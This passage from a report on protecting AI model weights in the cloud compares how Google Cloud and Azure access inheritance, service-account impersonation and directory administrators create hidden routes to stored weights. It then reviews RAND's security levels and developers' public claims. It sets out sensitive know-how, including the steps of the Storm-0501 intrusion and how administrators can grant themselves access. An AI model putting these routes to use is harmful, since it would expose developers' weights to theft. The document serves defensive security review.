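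Suppose the developer creates a project called Weights and gives read access to one identity, which its servers use. Three years earlier, someone granted the data platform team the Storage Object Admin role on the whole organization so that the team could clean up old files. The role lets its holders read, add and delete files in every bucket below the level where it was granted. Everyone on that team can therefore read the weights as soon as they are uploaded.

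This is the trust path that differs most from AWS. A read from another AWS account needs permission from both accounts, whereas Google Cloud adds its allow policies together:

readers = (B ∪ P ∪ F ∪ O) ∖ D

B, P, F and O are the sets of principals that the policies on the bucket, project, folder and organization allow to read the weights. D is the set of principals that a deny policy blocks. If the four allow policies name 1, 3, 12 and 40 people, with no one named twice, and no deny policy applies, 56 people can read the weights.

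The weights team can't fix this in the project's allow policy, which can only add access. The team may not know about the problem, because Google Cloud shows an inherited grant only to people with permission to view the policy of the folder or organization it comes from. A reviewer with full control of the Weights project could read its entire policy, find only one reader, and miss those with inherited access.

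### What can an organization administrator grant herself?

In Google Cloud, an Organization Administrator can change the allow policy on the organization and on every folder and project. Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM* doesn't list reading stored files among the role's permissions, but Google warns that permission to change these policies lets its holder grant all other permissions. An organization administrator can therefore give herself a role that can read the bucket holding the weights, then download them.

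An AWS management account usually gets access to the weight account through a role inside it that someone could find and delete, but Weights contains no such role.

Even organization administrators have someone above them. Google ties each organization to an account for Google Workspace, its email and documents service, or for Cloud Identity, which only manages sign-ins. The super admin of that account can assign roles in Google Cloud by default. If the head of IT support uses the super admin login to fix people's email, a thief who steals that session could make themselves an organization administrator and then reach the weights.

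Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* advises companies to keep the super admin account separate from the organization administrators, avoid using it day to day, and lock away the security key for the first one created. These precautions are sensible, but the super admin still belongs in any count of who can reach the weights.

### How does one service account become another?

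Programs on Google Cloud use identities called service accounts. A principal with the right permission can impersonate a service account by getting a temporary credential and acting with that account's access. Google Cloud's *Service account impersonation* compares this to AWS's AssumeRole request.

Impersonation can also form a chain. If the developer rebuilt Priya's route to the weights on Google Cloud, the route would go through service accounts called deployer, model-server and weight-reader. Priya would need the Service Account Token Creator role on deployer, deployer would need it on model-server, and model-server would need it on weight-reader. She could then name the whole chain in a single request, as Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* explains. The credential she got back would represent only weight-reader.

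On AWS, each step between accounts needs permission on both sides. Google Cloud needs a grant only on the service account that the caller wants to impersonate. But a service account is a resource inside a project, so it also inherits grants, and the weights team can't rely on the account's own policy to see everyone who can impersonate weight-reader. If someone gave Priya the Token Creator role on the whole organization, she could impersonate weight-reader directly.

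AWS limits chained sessions to an hour. Google Cloud's access tokens also last up to an hour by default, but an organization policy can raise this limit to 12 hours for chosen service accounts, and Google's instructions for chained requests include this option.

Google Cloud's logs are more helpful because most audit logs record both identities when someone impersonates a service account. The weights team might therefore see who impersonated weight-reader without asking another team for its logs. A developer should test how the logs record a longer chain before relying on this.

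The logs won't identify the contractor who can change ModelServer's software if they act through that software. A program running on a server normally uses the service account attached to that server, and Google Cloud then records only the service account. Google warns that letting developers run code on privileged machines can give them extra access and make it hard to prove who did what.

### Which policies can limit inherited access?

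A deny policy is the best way to handle the data platform team's old grant because it overrides any role a person holds, including inherited ones. Google Cloud's *Deny policies* gives the example of a group that can manage service account keys throughout a folder, except in one production project, where a deny policy blocks them.

For Weights, the developer could deny reads to everyone except weight-reader and the identity that uploads new weights. It should also block every identity except model-server from impersonating weight-reader, because an intruder who impersonates weight-reader gets its exemption. Deny policies cover only some permissions. Google Cloud's *Introducing IAM Deny* lists Cloud Storage as a supported service, but the developer should check that the current list of supported permissions includes both reading the weights and impersonating weight-reader, then test the policy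 on an empty bucket.

Google Cloud also has boundary policies, which limit what a set of principals can access. These are closer to AWS's SCPs than to its RCPs, because they restrict only the company's own people and programs. Deny policies resemble RCPs, because they protect a resource from any caller.

A boundary policy is an awkward way to keep staff out of one project. According to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*, each policy lists only what people may access, and someone under several policies may access anything on any of the lists. The developer would have to list every folder except the one that holds Weights. If a colleague later applied a second policy that listed the whole organization, everyone would be eligible for Weights again. Boundary policies seem more useful for stopping model-server from writing to somebody else's bucket, provided the policy's version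 covers the permission involved.

Managing deny policies requires a role on the organization, according to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, so even an owner of Weights can't normally remove one. An organization administrator probably could, because she can change the organization's allow policy to grant herself the Deny Admin role, unless another deny rule stops her. Her role also lets her delete the bindings that apply boundary policies to people. Google recommends an alert for any change to an allow policy, which should at least make it visible if she grants herself the role.

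### Subscriptions and management groups in Azure

Azure's equivalent of an AWS account is a subscription. A company can organize its subscriptions into management groups, which work much like folders and are unrelated to AWS's management account. They all sit under one root management group, which belongs to the company's directory in Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages its users and sign-ins.

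Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* explains that a role assigned on a management group applies to every subscription and resource below it. If the research platform team has the Owner role on a group called Research, and someone places a subscription that stores model weights in that group, the team also gets the Owner role on that subscription.

The developer could put the weights subscription directly under the root, where it would inherit only what applies to the whole company. Microsoft advises customers to limit assignments at that level to those they "must have". The subscription would also lose any protective policies attached to Research, so somebody would have to copy them over.

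### How does a global administrator get into every subscription?

A Global Administrator manages the company's Entra directory and has no access to Azure resources by default, because Microsoft keeps directory and Azure permissions separate. But Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that only Global Administrators can use. An administrator who turns it on becomes a User Access Administrator over every Azure subscription and management group in the directory. She can then assign herself a role that lets her read the files in the weights subscription.

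ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* calls the switch a "break-glass" option for emergencies in which a company has lost its other administrators. That is a good reason to have the switch, but the weights team can't opt out of it.

Many companies make people request the Global Administrator role for a few hours at a time through Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service, but Microsoft warns that giving the role back doesn't turn the switch off. If an administrator forgets to turn it off, someone who steals her password a month later could still assign roles in the weights subscription, even though a list of current global administrators wouldn't include her. Azure records the use of the switch in a directory-level log, so a team that watched only its own subscription's activity would miss it.

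A group called Storm-0501 has used the switch and then made itself Owner of victims' subscriptions, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalog of attack techniques. To get that far in one company, CyberScoop reports, the group found a non-human identity with Global Administrator privileges and no MFA, reset its password in the company's on-premises directory, and let the normal synchronization carry the new password to the cloud. It then registered its own MFA method. As Owner, it stole keys that let it copy data out. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering Microsoft's report on the group, adds that the attackers then deleted snapshots.

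Storm-0501's attack is stronger evidence of the danger of central authority than any of the AWS cases, because the group went from the company's directory to its stored data. The reports don't mention model weights, but the same steps would have led to a subscription in that directory that stored them.

### What do managed identities in build systems add?

Azure can create a managed identity for a resource such as a virtual machine, so that programs running on it can sign in without a stored password. Build servers often have a managed identity, and anyone who can run a job on the server can use it, as on AWS.

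Inheritance makes it easy to give such an identity too much access. An AWS build system needs a role in each account, but on Azure a single assignment on a management group covers every subscription below it, including those added later. Microsoft lists giving an automated tool access to all subscriptions as a reason for a global administrator to use the switch, and the tool would keep that access after the administrator turned the switch off.

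Managed identities don't normally assume one another as AWS roles do. An intruder usually gets a second identity by changing the software on a machine that has it, or by attaching it to a machine they control. A search for role chains would miss both methods, so the reviewer has to check who can change each machine that can read the weights.

### The three providers compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
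|---|---|---|---|
| Container used for isolation | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Highest authority | Management account | Organization administrators, and above them the Workspace or Cloud Identity super admin | Global administrators of the Entra directory |
| How access passes downward | Through roles and services that reach into each account | Automatically, from the organization and folders | Automatically, from management groups |
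| How one workload identity becomes another | Assuming a role, with permission on both sides between accounts | Impersonation, with a grant on the target or above it | Usually by controlling a machine that has the other identity |
| Do central guardrails bind the highest authority? | SCPs don't. RCPs appear to, until an administrator detaches them | Deny policies can, until an administrator gives herself the role to delete them | Azure Policy restricts subscription owners, but a global administrator can make herself Owner at the root and change it |

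Azure Policy mainly controls how people set up resources, for example which regions they can use. It therefore protects weights less directly than an RCP or a deny policy that names the permitted readers.

### Which findings carry over?

The backward search also works on Google Cloud and Azure, but the graph needs extra points. On Google Cloud, the reviewer should add the organization and each folder above Weights, then list everyone with a role there that could lead to the weights. On Azure, the reviewer should do the same for the management groups. On both clouds, the reviewer should add the directory as a separate point, since its administrators can give themselves access.

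The paths through software and through stray copies of the weights also exist in Google Cloud and Azure, almost unchanged. Under all three providers' access policies, an altered program gets the same access as the original if both use the same identity.

Other findings depend on AWS's design. The default organization role, the exemption from SCPs, root sessions and the one-hour limit on chaining have no exact counterparts in Google Cloud or Azure. A reviewer who used an AWS checklist on Google Cloud might search Weights for a role that trusts the center, find none, and wrongly conclude that central administrators could not access it.

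A separate organization changes more on Google Cloud and Azure than on AWS. An AWS customer can create a second organization and keep using the same company directory. Google Cloud requires a second Workspace or Cloud Identity account, because each account can have only one organization. On Azure, the developer must move a subscription to a different directory to remove it from the old global administrators' control. On both platforms, the developer therefore has to separate the sign-in systems too, but copying users into the old and new systems from one outside source could undo much of the benefit.

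Google recommends using folders rather than multiple organizations for parts of a company that need separate management. This is reasonable for most departments, but a folder for weights would still be under the same organization administrators and super admin.

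## What do security standards and AI developers say about separating weights?

The main security advice for AI developers contains little about cloud accounts. It covers storage, devices, networks and people, so developers have to work out which of their trust paths each recommendation would close.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current advice builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a nonprofit research organization. RAND interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights. The experts helped score how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each should stop. As a starting point, it put each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it protects against.

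| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect trust paths |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Give people only the permissions they need, and log access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Track which people, services and roles can access what |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Limit how many people have access, and require two people to approve sensitive code |
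| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolate the storage, limit outgoing data in hardware, and verify how software was built |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Disconnect the network completely or use specialized hardware, and let nobody work alone |

Some of the 38 attack vectors, such as stealing a less secure copy of the weights or tampering with code the company builds on, match trust paths described earlier. Trust between accounts isn't listed separately, but an intruder's use of Priya's role chain would probably come under "expanding illegitimate access".

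RAND isn't entirely consistent about copies. Its summary of SL2 says it is critical to centralize all copies on a limited number of controlled, monitored systems. But its detailed SL2 measures accept that a company may have "multiple untracked copies", as long as it prevents or regularly searches for copies that break the rules. Researchers lose the ability to make extra copies only at SL3. A developer that wants to count the accounts that can reach its weights needs the stricter rule, because the count starts from a full list of copies.

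### Does RAND ask developers to count indirect access?

It doesn't explicitly require checking who can act as a given role. The closest measure is SL2's tracking of people, services and roles, which a security team could satisfy just by listing ModelServer and WeightReader.

RAND's definition of "sensitive interactions" includes code that can access the weights, and any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. Read strictly, it covers ModelServer's trust policy, the build system's settings and the organization's SCPs. At SL2, RAND calls for a record of these interactions, and at SL3, a security review before they take effect. A developer that applied the definition fully would control most of the paths described earlier, but it would have to find them first, and RAND gives no method for doing so.

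RAND's limits on how many people can have each kind of access at SL3 are also ambiguous. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts the output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. Suppose the developer with the central pipeline has authorized five people to make copies, but thirty more engineers could use the pipeline to give themselves the same access. RAND's phrase "the ability to make copies" suggests that all 35 count, which would put the developer over the limit of 20, but the developer could easily report only five.

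The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, have access. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

### When do insiders, build systems and administrators come in?

RAND first covers insider threats at SL3, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's identity. An intruder would use most of the trust paths in the 12-account example this way.

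The requirements for build systems get stricter from SL2 to SL4. At SL2, the developer follows general guidelines for secure software development. At SL3, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this, so the contractor who can change ModelServer's software couldn't do so alone. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. This would prevent an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers from proposing a change, approving it and having it take effect overnight.

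SL4 also requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for verifying how software was built. RAND cautions that SLSA doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or cover the other packages a program relies on.

No level has a measure specifically for the administrators of a cloud organization. The two-person rule and the limits on people should cover them, if the developer applies those measures to them. RAND's requirement for independent layers of security may be more useful. SL3 calls for two layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and SL5 calls for eight. An SCP and an RCP wouldn't count as two layers, because one administrator in the management account can detach both. Nor would a bucket policy and a key policy if the same people can edit them.

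At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover the keys that protect the weights, even if losing a key means losing the data. A management account that can help reset the weight account's root password seems incompatible with that rule.

### Can a weight account meet SL3?

An ordinary weight account on standard AWS probably can't meet RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). At that level, RAND says that weights in the cloud should be on a network dedicated to sensitive data, and gives "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS" as its example. It also says that the machines storing the weights shouldn't be shared with other organizations, as machines at cloud providers commonly are. Stricter account policies don't change which network the weights are on or who shares the machines.

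Under SL3, authorized people should also work with the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, and never have direct read access. Priya's role chain lets her download the weights, so it would break this rule even if her manager had approved it.

SL4 adds a limit that doesn't depend on permissions. RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to limit the combined data leaving the protected area to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this would be 50 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need 20 years to copy all of it. If the thief first reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4, which RAND says can preserve decent performance, copying them would take five years.

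Such a limit would slow theft through every trust path out of the protected area, including paths nobody had found. But the developer would have to keep the servers that load the weights inside that area, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this isolation. Its experts disagreed about rate limits, with some calling them very useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

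### Guidance published since 2024

RAND described its security levels as a rough guide rather than a standard, but they are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to research ideas and says the new levels build on those for weights rather than replace them.

The more general *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published on February 12, covers AI systems of all kinds and includes a tool that suggests controls based on a user's answers. In its detailed table, RAND tells developers to isolate the weight storage of deployed models "to prevent external access and interaction" and to segment the systems that process weights. Neither instruction covers how to treat an account that can reach the storage through another account, and the table has no instruction to count such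 accounts. The shorter list in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers encryption, access restrictions and the use of secure servers, but omits both instructions.

The table also recommends regular backups of the weights in secure locations, which would add to the copies the developer has to check.

The most detailed design for separation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in one building and runs only signed code, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if other defenses fail. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

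This design would remove most of the paths that depend on cloud accounts, since an outside management account would have no connection to the enclave. An intruder would still have a path through software if they could get malicious code tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues also say the design might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The document is a first draft. It thanks security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. These acknowledgments are therefore not evidence that either company stores its weights this way.

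Other standards are less complete or concern a different layer. NIST, the US standards agency, is still developing controls for AI developers that will cover model weights, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on October 20, 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises treating the places that store checkpoints as highly privileged systems. It also puts the network that manages server hardware in the most sensitive category, "Tier 0". That rule is about hardware, but a similar one for management accounts would be useful.

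### What has OpenAI said about its weights?

In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five unnamed people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns about internal security since before late 2022, including with the company's leaders and board. One concern was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

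Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI denied keeping its models' weights in the shared code repository. OpenAI added that separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects.

This separates the weights from the source code, which is different from separating cloud accounts. The reported reply does not specify whether the restricted systems have their own accounts, who administers them, or which build systems supply their software. The unnamed sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change, while OpenAI said it regularly checks its tools. Neither side is reported to have said whether any of these tools can load the weights. If one can, anyone able to change it has the same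 power as the contractor in the earlier example.

These articles don't mention any outsider who has confirmed where OpenAI keeps its weights. On November 3, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems would help challenge its defenses in a security exercise, but the exercise had produced no findings when it was announced.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could study how the company builds and deploys its models. This access might let them check who can access the weights, but the article doesn't list that as one of their tasks. The arrangement is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see. Anthropic will pay its first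 evaluator, Accenture, which is already a business partner.

### How to read a developer's security claims

RAND wrote in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Those policies may have become more specific since. A developer's policy or system card still needs careful reading, because its statements can be true while a trust path to the weights remains open.

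| A developer could truthfully say | What this would leave open |
|---|---|
| "We store weights separately" | Whether the storage has its own account, and which other accounts can reach it |
| "Two people must approve access to weights" | Servers with permanent access, and anyone who can change their software |
| "Few administrators can enter the weight account" | Administrators of the management account and its delegates |
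| "We sign all our software" | Who can sign it, and who can turn off the check |

A statement that an outside firm reviewed the company's security has a similar problem unless it says what the firm examined.

### One estimate of developers' security levels

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI on May 30, 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some were at a much lower level. She said the estimate was her own and "not publicly stated anywhere".

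Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she talks to people at these companies but has a reason to stress how much work remains. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. SL2 forbids this, so any company that allowed it had not fully met that level. Her estimate is now well over a year old and does not give a level for any particular company. If the estimate was right, most developers were only starting to meet the level that covers insiders.

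### Should developers publish more?

A full description of the trust paths to the weights would help an intruder. In the Token Security case, the danger was that someone without access to the roles and keys could learn which ones mattered. For SL4, RAND tells companies to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive and to use some monitoring systems that most employees can't see.

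But RAND also gives a good reason for some openness. If a stolen model could endanger the public, one security team's unusual view of the risks could affect people outside the company. Governments then need enough information to judge whether a developer's security measures work.

The developer could show the details to outside testers without publishing them. RAND requires an outside review from SL2 onward, and at SL3 it requires that testers get the system's design, its code and employee credentials. The testers would also need the full set of permissions, because the TAC program missed over a quarter of the artificial cases when a company disclosed only some of its permissions.

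The developer could then publish how many accounts and people can reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and say who checked the count and when. It should also state which kinds of path the count includes, because leaving out the build system or the management account is an easy way to get a low number. Publishing this would give an intruder little help, since it wouldn't require naming any accounts or roles.
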